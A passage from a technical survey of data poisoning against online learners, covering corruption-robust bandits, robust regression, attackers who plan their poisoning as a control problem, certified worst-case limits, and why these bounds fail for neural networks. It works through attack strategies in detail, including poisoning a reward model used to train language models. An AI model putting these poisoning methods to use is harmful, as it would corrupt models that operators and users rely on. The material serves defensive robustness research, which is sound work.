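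Lykouris and colleagues measure the attack by a total budget C, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. Their algorithm runs several copies of the elimination method in parallel and gives some copies far fewer rounds than others. A copy that receives 1% of the rounds also receives about 1% of the corruption, so it learns slowly but reliably, and its results can override those of the faster copies. The algorithm doesn't require C as an input.

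Later work reduced the regret that corruption adds. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues never drops an arm for good and bases its choices in each phase only on data from the previous phase, but an attacker could still make one of its phases much longer than planned. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fixed the phase lengths in advance, which removed the factor K from the added regret. Zimmert and Seldin had reached a similar bound in 2021 with a method that solves an optimisation problem in every round.

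In the table, Δ is an arm's gap, which is how far its average reward falls below the best arm's. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms, so the numbers show only how fast the bounds grow relative to each other.

| Algorithm | Bound on regret | Ten arms, every gap 0.1, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K × C × sum of 1/Δ | 90,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | K × C + sum of 1/Δ | 1,090 |
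| Hu and Chen | C + sum of 1/Δ | 190 |

Hu and Chen's full bound has one more term, which depends on neither T nor C. With gaps of 0.1, no learner can lose more than 0.1 per round on average, so the first bound in the table is uninformative for streams shorter than 900,000 rounds. Gupta and colleagues' swapping example shows that regret proportional to C is unavoidable.

In all three of these models, the attacker has to commit to the corruption before seeing which arm the learner has drawn. An attacker who sees the choice first is stronger, because many algorithms try some arms only rarely and scale up the rewards they observe to compensate. If the learner tries an arm 1% of the time, it multiplies the observed reward by 100, so an attacker who waits for those rounds gets 100 times the effect from the same budget.

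*Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) handles this attacker when each action is a list of d numbers and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The paper's bound on clean regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms, which matches the known lower bound. The learner must know C, and the method is too slow to run in practice when the set of actions is large.

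An algorithm that isn't given C is much more vulnerable to this attacker. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) discusses an earlier result about such algorithms. If one guarantees regret R on clean data, an attacker with a budget of about R/d can force regret proportional to T. R is usually about d√T, so a budget of about √T is enough. An operator can supply an overestimate of C and keep a valid guarantee, but the regret bound grows with the overestimate.

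### A fixed share of corrupted labels

When the corruption budget grows in proportion to the stream, most of these bounds level off at a constant error. How large that error has to be depends on what the attacker controls. In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020) studied online linear regression in which each round is open to corruption with probability ε, and the attacker can choose any label for the open rounds. The inputs can be arbitrary and can depend on the learner's past predictions.

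If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, with ε below one half, the algorithm's average squared error against the true, noiseless answers settles at about ε²σ² log(1/ε), where σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise. With 5% of labels corrupted, that is about 0.75% of the noise variance, up to a constant factor. The error doesn't depend on R, the largest size of the true answers, so an attacker gains nothing in the long run from more extreme labels.

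The result depends on the corrupted rounds being random. Suppose 95% of the inputs are 0 and the other 5% are 1, and the attacker corrupts exactly the rounds where the input is 1. The clean rounds carry no information about the weight, so no learner can distinguish R from −R, and the average squared error is at least of order εR². With R = 1 and σ = 0.1, that is about 0.05, against 0.000075 for random corruption, ignoring constants in both. Chen and colleagues prove the same limit for an attacker who corrupts random rounds but can change the inputs as well as the labels. People who control accounts on a platform usually decide what they submit, so the weaker guarantee applies to them.

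Chen and colleagues also prove that fitting the data by minimising any convex loss can't match their result, because the error grows with R. The proof covers absolute error and the Huber loss, which statisticians have long used to reduce the influence of outliers. Chen and colleagues instead use an algorithm that alternates between a least-squares fit and a step that reweights the examples.

### What is lost without convexity

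The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so a bound on linearised regret no longer implies a bound on regret in the loss itself. The linearised bound for gradient descent still holds, because its proof is algebra that applies to any sequence of vectors of length at most G. The filter's counting argument doesn't use convexity either.

Suppose a loss has two valleys, one with a minimum of 0 and the other with a minimum of 0.5. A model at the bottom of the higher valley has a gradient of zero, so it adds nothing to the linearised regret and doesn't move. But its loss is 0.5 higher per round than that of a model at the bottom of the lower valley, so its actual regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,000.

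An attacker can exploit this by using a fixed number of corrupted rounds to push the model from the lower valley into the higher one. Training on clean examples then keeps it there, and the clean regret grows for as long as the stream runs. With convex losses, k corrupted rounds could add at most DGk to the clean regret.

Some non-convex losses are invex, meaning that every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum, so they have no second valley of this kind. *LEARN* (2024) uses such a loss for online learning with an unknown number of outliers. Neural network losses are not invex in general.

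## Attackers who react to the model, and certified limits on them

The bounds on corrupted rounds hold for every attacker within the budget, so proving them doesn't require finding the best attack. One way to find it is to treat poisoning as a control problem. The model's parameters are the state, the poisoned example is the action, and the update rule determines how each action changes the state. The attacker looks for a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state.

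### Planning an attack without knowing the future

Zhang and colleagues include the incoming clean example in the state as well, because their attacker pays for the distance between that example and its replacement. At each step the attacker's cost is

cost = weight × distance from the attacker's goal + size of the change.

The attacker's goal can be a particular target model, any model far from the correct one, or a wrong answer on one chosen input. Later costs count for less. Zhang and colleagues discounted them by 1% per step, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value. The best policy has the lowest expected total cost after discounting.

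Finding that policy exactly would require knowing the distribution of future clean examples, so Zhang and colleagues tested two approximations. A planning attacker uses past examples to simulate a possible future, computes the best series of changes for it, makes only the first change, and plans again at the next step. Engineers call this model predictive control. A reinforcement-learning attacker learns a policy by trial and error on simulated streams, then applies it without further training.

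In their first test, the victim kept two cluster centres and moved them towards incoming data. The clean data came from two overlapping groups centred on −1 and +1. The victim's centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3, so the clean data pulled against the attack throughout. Over 500 steps the total costs were:

| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy, counting only the next model | 3,372 |
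| Planning | 1,265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,267 |
| Clairvoyant, knowing the whole stream | 1,256 |

The planning and reinforcement-learning attackers both came within 1% of the clairvoyant one, so their ignorance of future data gave the victim almost no protection. Every clean example came from the same distribution, which made future data easy to simulate. The clairvoyant result comes from the best attack a numerical solver found, and because the problem isn't convex, a better attack may exist.

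The greedy attacker achieved only 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's cost reduction. The successful attackers made large changes early on to drive the centres towards their targets, and afterwards needed only small changes to hold them there. Wang and Chaudhuri had found a similar pattern with an attacker who knew the whole stream and wanted to maximise cumulative harm. Their most effective attack overall used part of its budget at the start and spread the rest over the stream. On two of their four datasets, the best share to use at the start was usually three quarters. On the two image datasets, it ranged from zero to three quarters, depending on how fast the learning rate decayed.

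Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on ten real data streams, five for logistic regression and five for clustering. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on all seven streams where it could look 80 steps ahead. On the other three, computing time limited it to 20 steps, and the reinforcement-learning attacker outperformed it. Planning could take up to 24 hours for 300 steps, which is too slow for many streams. The reinforcement-learning attacker did its 24 hours of computing before the attack began.

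They also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing the clean distribution. The limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of clean examples the attacker has seen, but its constant is very large. If the stream draws from 100 distinct examples, the limit exceeds the largest possible total cost until the attacker has seen about 1.4 million examples. In the real-data tests, attackers who had seen 1,000 clean examples beforehand often matched the clairvoyant attacker. The limit therefore gives an operator no reason to think that keeping the data distribution secret will protect the model.

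### An exact result for label attacks

How far an attacker of this kind pushes the model depends on the price of each change. *Attacks on Online Learners* derives the relationship exactly for a linear learner and an attacker who alters only labels. A fixed model, called the teacher, supplies the correct label for each input. A second model of the same form, called the student, learns from the stream. The attacker has a target function and mixes its labels into the correct ones:

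altered label = (1 − a) × correct label + a × target label.

At a = 0 the student sees correct labels, and at a = 1 it sees only the attacker's. The attacker pays for the student's remaining distance from the target, and pays a price C for making a large. If the batches are very large and a stays constant, the student settles a fraction a of the way from the teacher to the target. In the long run, then, the attacker wants to minimise

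(1 − a)² + C a².

The minimum is at a = 1/(C + 1). The student ends up a fifth of the way to the target when C = 4, half when C = 1, and four fifths when C = 1/4.

The student's position changes smoothly with C, but its accuracy doesn't. Suppose the target function gives the opposite of every correct label. A student that has moved a fraction d of the way toward this target outputs (1 − 2d) times the correct value, so it gets every sign right when d is below one half and every sign wrong when d is above it. As C falls from 1.1 to 0.9, d rises from 0.48 to 0.53, and accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. An operator who monitored only accuracy would get no warning as the student approached the halfway point.

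Small batches help the attacker. *Attacks on Online Learners* works out the case of a greedy attacker who picks one value of a for each batch of P examples. On average, the student's weights settle a fraction

d = 1/(C × P/(P + 2) + 1)

of the way to the target. With C = 1, that is 0.75 for single examples, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. When each batch holds one example, the attacker can make a large change if the input gives a lot of leverage over the student, and a small one otherwise. In a large batch these differences average out. An attacker who can set a separate change for each label gets 0.75 at any batch size.

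If the attacker can reach only a share ρ of each large batch, the effective value of C rises to C/ρ. With C = 1 and ρ = 5%, the student moves less than 5% of the way to the target. This calculation assumes the attacker ignores the clean examples when choosing a.

The greedy attacker in *Attacks on Online Learners* came close to a clairvoyant one in simulations, whereas Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker barely improved on no attack. The difference comes from how much weight each attacker gives to the next model's cost. A change made now keeps influencing the student until it forgets, so the first attacker multiplies that cost by roughly the number of steps that forgetting takes, about 50 in the simulations. Zhang and colleagues' attacker counts it only once. A one-step attack can therefore be nearly optimal if the attacker sets this weight well, and it takes far less computing than planning.

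The formula is exact only for linear learners, but other models behaved similarly. On synthetic data, a perceptron with a nonlinear output function and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units closely followed the curve for linear learners. On real images, logistic regression and LeNet, a small convolutional network, were tested on handwritten 1s and 7s, and two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on photographs of cats and dogs. In all four models, accuracy collapsed once the penalty for attacking fell below a critical value, and small batches again made the attacks more effective.

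These results are weaker evidence about neural networks than the list of models might suggest. VGG11 and ResNet18 were pretrained on a large image collection, and only their last layer kept learning during the attack, so the attacked part was close to a linear model. LeNet updated all its parameters, but its results come from single runs. In the image tests the attacker could also alter every label, and none of the models had a defence.

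### A bound that holds for every policy

Experiments like these measure what particular attackers achieved, whereas Bose and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any attacker, including one who reacts to the model. In their setting, at each step there is a probability ε that the attacker can submit any example from an allowed set. Otherwise, the example is drawn at random from a fixed clean distribution.

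Under any fixed policy, a long run spends some share of its time at each combination of parameter value and submitted example. The average loss is the sum of the losses at these combinations, weighted by their shares. The shares must also be consistent with the update rule, so that the run arrives at each parameter value as often as it leaves. The average loss and these conditions are both linear in the shares, so finding the best attack is a linear programme, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Because the parameters vary continuously, the programme has infinitely many variables, and a computer cannot solve it directly.

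Every linear programme has a companion problem, called its dual, that provides upper bounds. Here the dual involves a function λ that assigns a number to every parameter value. Choose any λ, and let B be the largest value, over all parameters θ and all examples the attacker may submit, of

loss(θ) + expected λ(next θ) − λ(θ).

Theorem 1 of Bose and colleagues states that no attacker's long-run average loss can exceed B.

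The reason is short. By the definition of B, at every step

loss now ≤ B + λ(current θ) − expected λ(next θ).

When we add this up over T steps, each λ term in the middle cancels with its neighbour, which leaves

average loss ≤ B + (λ(first θ) − expected λ(last θ))/T.

The last term shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, provided λ has a minimum. The attacker's policy doesn't appear because B is already a maximum over every state and action.

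The function λ measures how well placed the attacker is. If a poisoned example does little harm now but moves the model towards parameters from which more harm is possible, λ rises, and this counts as progress for the attacker. High loss from a favourable position counts for less, because causing it leaves the attacker less well placed. With λ = 0, B is the highest loss at any allowed parameter value, as if the attacker could hold the model there forever. The best choice of λ gives the exact worst case under some technical conditions. Other choices give bounds that are too high but still valid.

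### The running average, worked through

This example uses the running average with η = 0.1. Clean examples have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker controls each step with probability 0.05 and can then submit any value from −1 to +1. The loss is the squared error, θ².

Without an attack, each update keeps 81% of the mean squared error and adds 0.01 from the new example. The error settles at 0.01/0.19 = 0.0526, where the 19% removed equals the 0.01 added. If the attacker always submits +1, the estimate shifts by 0.05 on average and the mean squared error rises to 0.0550, the most an attacker who ignores the model can achieve.

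An attacker who watches the model can do more damage than the constant attack. The attacker submits +1 whenever the estimate is above zero and −1 whenever it is below, so the poison always pushes the estimate in the direction of its existing error. If the clean data follow a normal distribution, this raises the mean squared error to about 0.062, adding roughly four times as much error as the constant attack does. Watching the stream didn't help the attacker earlier, when harm meant drift from the clean run. It helps here because harm means distance from the truth, so the attacker can increase it by amplifying the estimate's random errors.

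For the certificate, try λ(θ) = aθ² with some positive number a. The next estimate is 0.9θ plus a tenth of the new example, so with the attacker's best choice of example, B is the largest value over θ of

0.01a + 0.009a|θ| − (0.19a − 1)θ².

If a is below 1/0.19, or about 5.26, the expression grows without limit as θ moves away from zero and there is no finite bound. Above that, the maximum is

B = 0.01a + (0.009a)²/(4(0.19a − 1)).

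| a | Certified limit on mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | 0.134 |
| 5.5 | 0.0686 |
| 5.8 | 0.0647 |
| 6.5 | 0.0686 |
| 8 | 0.0825 |

The best value of a is close to 5.8, so no attacker can push the long-run mean squared error above 0.0647. In this symmetric case, the attack that pushes away from zero is the worst possible one. The bound is about 4% above the total error under that attack, and it overstates the error the attack adds by about a quarter. This gap comes from the shape of λ. The bound would be exact if the estimate always sat about 0.25 away from zero, but a real estimate keeps crossing zero, where the attacker can add less error.

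For an estimate with many dimensions, Bose and colleagues replace *a* with a matrix and add a linear term. Finding the best quadratic λ is then a convex problem that standard software can solve. Their printed condition is impossible to satisfy because of a sign error, but reversing the sign of one term fixes it.

### From averages to linear classifiers

Bose and colleagues apply the same method to a classifier that learns from one example at a time. Write z for an example's features multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, with features scaled so that z is never longer than 1. The model's score on the example is θ·z, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The hinge loss is zero if the score is at least 1, and otherwise 1 minus the score. Each update is

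new θ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if the score is at most 1,

new θ = (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

A regulariser of strength σ multiplies the weights by 1 − ση at every step, and a single example adds at most η to their length, so by the ceiling c/(1 − ρ) from the linear bounds, the attacker can't push the weights beyond a length of 1/σ. This limit is weak on its own. For the values of σ that Bose and colleagues tried, it allows an average hinge loss of anywhere from 18 to 334.

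The quadratic λ does better, but the update contains a switch, because an example moves the weights only if its score is low enough. Every clean example used to compute the certificate has its own switch, and checking every combination is impractical. Bose and colleagues make the problem solvable by relaxing it in several places:

- They solve one problem in which the attacker's example triggers an update and another in which it doesn't, and take the larger answer.
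- They let each clean example's switch take any value between 0 and 1, when in reality it is either on or off.
- They replace each product of a switch and a weight with a new variable, and use linear inequalities to keep it near the true product. This is called a McCormick relaxation.

The inequalities are exact when a switch is fully on or off, but loose in between. With σ = 0.01 and a switch at one half, the product for a weight of zero can be anywhere from −50 to 50. Each relaxation only adds options that no real attacker has, so the bound stays sound but gets looser. The method also extends to classifiers with more than two classes.

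A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is never higher than the average hinge loss. A certified loss of 0.3 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 30%, but one above 1 guarantees nothing about accuracy.

### Experiments with the certificate

An operator usually doesn't know the clean distribution before the stream begins. Bose and colleagues therefore choose the model's settings on a collection of similar distributions, by minimising

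clean loss + κ × certified worst-case loss,

averaged over the collection. The number κ determines how much clean performance the operator will give up for robustness.

In the first experiment, the model estimated the mean of 20-dimensional data, and the defence added random noise to each update. Bose and colleagues chose the noise using 10 randomly generated distributions and tested it on 50 others. They report that the defence "significantly outperforms training without defense" across a range of learning rates and poison shares.

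This result is hard to reconcile with Bose and colleagues' theory. Noise raises the error on clean data, and its only effect on the certificate is to raise the bound. In the running-average example, larger random errors would also let the attacker add more to the squared error. So noise can't reduce the worst-case squared error in the model as they describe it, and the experiment is weak evidence that noise protects a running average. Their formula for the clean error also leaves out the variance of the clean data. Without added noise, the formula gives zero, but the correct value in the example above is 0.0526. This mistake changes how the method weighs clean performance against robustness, but doesn't affect the certificate.

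The image experiments used pairs of classes from the MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) datasets. A pretrained network turned each image into a list of features, which Bose and colleagues reduced to 30 dimensions. Only the linear classifier that used these features kept learning. They chose its learning rate and regulariser strength from 25 combinations using other pairs of classes, such as four other pairs of digits for the classifier that separates 1s from 7s.

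Bose and colleagues ran three simple attacks against this classifier, and the damage stayed below the certified limit at poison shares of 1% to 5%. Two of the attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a harmful example, one in a single large step and the other in several smaller ones. The third flips the label of an arbitrary example. The paper plots the gap between the damage and the certified limit but doesn't state its size. None of the three attacks plans ahead, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such attacks can fall far short of the worst case. An attack that plans ahead would better test how tight the certified limit is.

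In their last experiment, Bose and colleagues studied a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a language model's response. Developers use these predictions to train the language model, so someone who poisons the ratings could influence what it learns to say. The experiment used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people scored responses from 0 to 4 for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The reward model was again linear, with 30 features taken from BERT, a pretrained language model.

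Some combinations of learning rate and regulariser had much higher certificates than others, and the simple attacks also did more damage to a model with poorly chosen settings. The certificate can therefore help compare settings even when it is loose. But the test does not closely match practice, because the layers that read the text were frozen, and developers generally train every layer of a reward model.

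### Bursts, shifting data and larger models

In this model, every step has the same chance of being open to the attacker, so an attacker can't save up poisoned examples and send them all at once, as someone who controls 5% of a platform's accounts could. In the running-average example, suppose the attacker controls 500 of 10,000 steps, takes them consecutively, and submits +1 each time. The estimate is within 0.1 of +1 after 22 steps and stays there until the attack ends. The mean squared error over the whole stream is then about 0.099, well above the certified 0.0647, although the attacker still controls only 5% of the steps. The certificate is still correct because it applies only to attackers who can't choose when to act.

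For a finite run, the limit on the average also includes the correction term divided by T, which is small if the model starts near the truth. With a = 5.8 and a starting estimate of 2, this term adds at most 23/T, or 0.0023 over 10,000 steps.

The certificate holds only if the clean distribution is known and stays fixed. For the classifier, Bose and colleagues treat a finite sample of clean examples as the entire distribution, so the proof covers new data only approximately. Choosing settings on similar datasets helps an operator who lacks the right data, but it doesn't produce a certificate for a distribution that nobody has sampled. The need for a fixed distribution is also a limitation, since operators often keep a model learning because its data change, as with the network traffic that the anomaly detector had to follow.

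Theorem 1 covers any update rule, including gradient descent on a neural network. To use it, someone has to find B, the maximum of an expression over all possible parameter values, and a large network has billions of parameters. If the search misses the true maximum, the result is no longer an upper bound. Bose and colleagues suggest using AI to find good choices of λ, since researchers have trained models to find similar functions that prove physical systems are stable. Even with a good λ, someone would still have to prove the value of B.

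As of October 2026, no published work appears to have extended this certificate to neural networks that keep learning under an attacker who reacts. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, take a different approach called randomised smoothing, which derives guarantees from random noise and sampling instead of following the parameters through training. They train on random subsets of the data with added noise, and certify predictions against attackers who alter a limited number of training examples by a limited amount. Their guarantees can also cover changes to the labels and to the input at test time.

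Sosnin and colleagues track the parameters and can bound every weight of a neural network, but only for one particular stream of clean data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) models a game in which an attacker poisons some of a sequence of tasks and a defender chooses a regulariser for each task.

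## Why bounds for linear learners fail for neural networks

The bounds for running averages and linear models depend on three properties of those models. Clean updates don't increase the drift if the learning rate is small enough. The effects of separate poisoned labels add up. A limit on how far the weights can move also limits how far the predictions can move. None of these properties holds in general for a neural network trained by gradient descent.

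### Updates that push models apart

Suppose two copies of a model have slightly different parameters, and both train on the same example. An update is contractive if it always brings the copies closer together, and expansive if it can push them further apart. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) worked out which losses lead to each kind of update. They wanted to know how much a trained model depends on any single training example, and the same question applies to an attacker who can change one example.

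How far an attack can steer the model depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Suppose the curvature stays between −1 and 1, the learning rate is 0.01, and an attack shifts the parameters by at most δ at each of 1,000 steps.

| Loss | Curvature | Existing drift is multiplied each step by at most | Drift after 1,000 steps is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
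| Strongly convex | 1 everywhere | 0.99 | 100δ |
| Convex | Between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1,000δ |
| Smooth but not convex | Between −1 and 1 | 1.01 | About 2.1 million δ |

The first limit is the ceiling c/(1 − ρ) from the linear bounds. In the last row, the first push can grow by 1% at every later step, which multiplies it by about 21,000 by the end.

The figure of 2.1 million is an upper bound, which the model would reach only if it spent all 1,000 steps in a region where the loss curves downwards as sharply as allowed, in exactly the direction of the drift. If no gradient is longer than G, each step can add at most 0.02G to the distance between the two copies, so the drift after 1,000 steps is at most 20G. The first bound is therefore tighter only for pushes smaller than about G/100,000.

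Clean training can turn a small push into a large drift. For example, the loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has valleys at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. A model at −0.0005 would roll down into the left valley. If a single poisoned example moves it to +0.0005, clean training takes it into the right valley instead, and after 1,000 steps it is almost 2 away from where it would have been. The poisoned example moved it by only 0.001, and clean updates produced the rest of the drift. The same push to a model at −0.5 would have no lasting effect.

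Hardt and colleagues prove a guarantee for losses that aren't convex, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in proportion to 1/t. With a curvature limit of 1 and a learning rate of exactly 1/t, a push at step 10 can grow at most 91-fold by step 1,000, compared with about 19,000-fold at a constant rate of 0.01. However, a model trained this way soon stops following new data. The proof also relies on the changed example arriving at a random time, which is usually late enough for the learning rate to have fallen, but an attacker who controls the timing can send it first.

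Hardt and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, makes the updates contractive again once it is stronger than the curvature. In the example with two valleys, however, decay this strong merges the valleys into one, with its lowest point at 0, where the ridge used to be. Poisoned data can then no longer push the model into the wrong valley, but the model can't learn the right one either.

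### A unit that stops learning

The table assumes a smooth loss, whose gradient changes gradually. But many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the ReLU's gradient jumps at zero.

Two copies of a single unit, f = max(0, wx), start at w = 0.0001 and w = −0.0001. Both train on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1, and every clean example has x = 1 and the label 1. One clean example moves the first copy to about 0.1 and leaves the second where it is. The gap between them grows about 500-fold in one step, and the factor would be larger if they started closer together on opposite sides of zero.

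This jump can make damage permanent. If the unit starts at the correct weight, w = 1, four poisoned examples with x = 1 and the label −2 lower the weight to 0.7, 0.43, 0.187 and then −0.032. The unit then outputs 0 for every positive input, and its gradient there is also 0. Clean training can't change the weight, so the loss stays at 0.5 per example for as long as the stream runs.

A linear learner, f = wx, also ends up at −0.032 after the same four examples. But each clean example then removes a tenth of its remaining error, and after 50 of them it is within 0.006 of the right answer.

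After three poisoned examples in a row, the unit still has a positive weight and recovers just as the linear learner does. A fourth switches it off for good, even in a stream of a million examples. If three clean examples follow each poisoned one, the weight never falls below 0.12, even though a quarter of the stream is poisoned. The share of examples an attacker can poison is therefore a poor guide to this kind of damage.

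An operator could protect this particular unit by rejecting negative labels and any input for which ηx² is 1 or more. While the unit is active,

new w = (1 − ηx²) w + ηxy,

so under these two rules a positive weight stays positive. The limit on inputs is nearly the same as the one the least-mean-squares guarantee needs. But the rule about labels doesn't carry over to a hidden unit inside a network. A hidden unit has no label of its own, and the layers above it determine which way each example pushes it. An ordinary label can push it below zero.

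The example proves that permanent damage is possible and that no bound like those for linear learners can hold for all ReLU networks. It doesn't show how often such damage happens, and in a large network other units may compensate for one that has switched off.

### When the weights set the learning rate

In a linear model, the operator's learning rate and the size of the input determine how far one example moves the prediction. In a network, the current weights matter as well. The simplest case is a factored linear network, f = abx, which uses the product of two weights where a linear model would use one. Write e for the error, abx − y. One gradient step on half the squared error gives

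new a = a − η e b x,

new b = b − η e a x.

Each weight's update is proportional to the other weight. For small steps, the network behaves like a linear learner whose learning rate is η(a² + b²).

Two such networks, one with a = b = 1 and the other with a = 10 and b = 0.1, both compute f = x, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart. If each trains with η = 0.01 on one example with x = 1 and the label 2, the output of the first rises from 1 to 1.02 and that of the second from 1 to 2. The second network also forgets quickly, and one clean example brings its output back to almost exactly 1. The imbalance that makes the second network faster to poison also makes such networks train faster, according to earlier findings cited by De Oliveira, Siami and Sontag (2023) in *On the ISS Property of the Gradient Flow*.

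Because the weights change during an attack, the combined effect of poisoned labels is no longer the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a model starts from a = b = 1 and trains with η = 0.1 on two examples, each with x = 1 and a clean label of 1. Raising only the first label to 2 leaves the output 0.160 too high after both steps, and raising only the second leaves it 0.210 too high. Raising both leaves it 0.409 too high, which is more than the 0.370 obtained by adding the separate effects.

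The difference is small here, but it makes a bound harder to prove. Suppose an attacker can change 10 of 1,000 labels. For a linear model, the worst case is the sum of the 10 largest individual effects, which takes 1,000 calculations to find. When effects interact, the worst set of 10 could be any of about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, and it may not include the labels with the largest individual effects.

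The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues handles this by giving the whole problem to a solver. Their formulas cover ReLU networks, but they need an on/off variable for each hidden unit every time the network trains on an example. All of their experiments use linear models. In one, a classifier passes four times over 80 examples, which requires 320 such variables for the loss. A layer of 100 ReLU units would add 32,000.

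An attacker can also make a factored network learn very slowly. When a and b are both close to zero, so are their updates. Starting from a = b = 1 with η = 0.01, 100 poisoned examples with the label −10 reduce both weights to about 0.000025. The output then needs about 1,060 clean steps with the label 1 to reach 0.5. After 200 poisoned examples, it needs about 2,120. A linear learner with the same learning rate needs at most about 310, however long the attack lasts, although its output falls much further during the attack.

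These numbers depend on a and b being exactly equal. If a and b differ even slightly, a long enough attack carries the output below zero, and the recovery time stops growing. But the network still learns slowly near zero, so any attack that leaves it there delays its recovery.

### Weights that move a little and outputs that move a lot

In the earlier linear classifier, moving the weights by 0.2 could change the total by at most 0.2. In a network, the layers multiply each other, so small changes in each layer can compound.

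In a chain of 100 layers with one weight each, all equal to 1, the output equals the input. Raising each weight by 0.02 moves the weight vector a Euclidean distance of only 0.2, but it raises the output for an input of 1 from 1 to about 7.2. The chain is an extreme case, because practical networks include shortcuts and normalising steps that reduce this effect. Still, we can infer little about a deep network's behaviour from a bound on its weights unless we also know how sensitive the output is to them. This compounding across layers is also one reason why methods that enclose each weight in an interval give loose bounds for networks.

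A large drift in the weights can also be harmless. In the factored network, changing a = b = 1 to a = b = −1 moves the weights by 2.83 but leaves every prediction the same.

### Treating a wide network as a linear model

All of these problems would disappear if a network behaved like a linear model throughout training. Very wide networks come close to this. Near its starting weights θ₀, a network's output is approximately

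f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ. The gradient at the starting weights acts as a fixed list of features, and training only sets their coefficients. A network whose weights stay close enough to their starting values for this approximation to be accurate is in the linearised regime, also called lazy training.

Widening a factored network can make its linear approximation more accurate. Suppose the network has m hidden units and its output is the sum of aᵢbᵢx over all units, divided by √m, with every weight starting at +1 or −1. The smallest weight change that raises the linearised output at x = 1 by D is spread across all the weights, so each moves by only D/(2√m). The error of the linear approximation is then at most D²/(4√m). For D = 1, this bound is 0.25 with one unit and 0.0025 with 10,000 units.

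However, the error grows with the square of D. If a stream moves the output by 100, the error at 10,000 units can reach 25. A model trained once on a fixed dataset may never move that far, but one that keeps learning from changing data could. Where the approximation holds, a network also can't learn new features, because the approximation fixes them at the start.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, built a certificate on the linearised regime. Their attacker can flip a limited share of the training labels, and the network trains until it reaches the minimum of a regularised hinge loss. For an infinitely wide network, the result is the same as that of a support vector machine, a classifier that compares each new input with the training examples. Its prediction for an input t is the sign of

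sum over training examples i of yᵢ cᵢ Q(t, i).

Here yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and training sets cᵢ to a number between 0 and a fixed limit. Q(t, i), the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar the network's gradients are for inputs t and i. It doesn't depend on the labels, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change it.

The certificate then works as follows:

1. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training process with a set of equations and inequalities that hold only at the minimum of the loss.
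2. They combine these with the attacker's choice of labels in one optimisation problem, which looks for the labels that push the prediction furthest towards the wrong side.
3. They remove products of variables from the problem. Each label takes only two values, so this step is exact, unlike the relaxed switches in Bose and colleagues' certificate.
4. A solver finds the worst case. If the prediction keeps its sign there, no permitted set of flips can change it.

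They tested this on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network such as papers linked by citations. On a two-class version of a citation dataset called Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes, they computed the share of 50 test predictions that would survive the worst set of flips:

| Network | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network with ReLUs | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
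| The same without the nonlinearity | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Ordinary network that ignores the links | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

These are averages over five runs, whose results varied by several percentage points or more, so the small differences between the first two rows may be noise. The gap was much larger on synthetic graphs, where 82% of predictions survived three flips without the nonlinearity and 48% with it.

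The certificate also shows how much robustness depends on the attacker's goal. Four flips chosen to do the most harm to one test node were enough to overturn any single Cora-ML prediction. An attacker who wants to change many predictions has to use the same flips for all of them, and against that attacker more than 40% of predictions were still safe for every graph network shown.

### Where the kernel certificate stops

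All of these results are for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, Sabanayagam and colleagues bound the difference between its output and the kernel's by a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Without the constant, the bound is 0.46 for 100 units, 0.092 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million. They write that the certificate becomes incomplete when the network isn't wide enough, and Sosnin and colleagues make the same point.

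A more serious problem may be that a certificate for the kernel is not sound for the real network. Suppose the certificate shows that the kernel's prediction stays on the right side of the decision boundary by 0.01 in the worst case, but the network's prediction can differ from the kernel's by 0.05. The attack might then succeed against the network. An operator could certify only predictions whose margin is larger than the gap, but that requires knowing the constant in the bound on the gap, and a narrow network might have few such predictions left.

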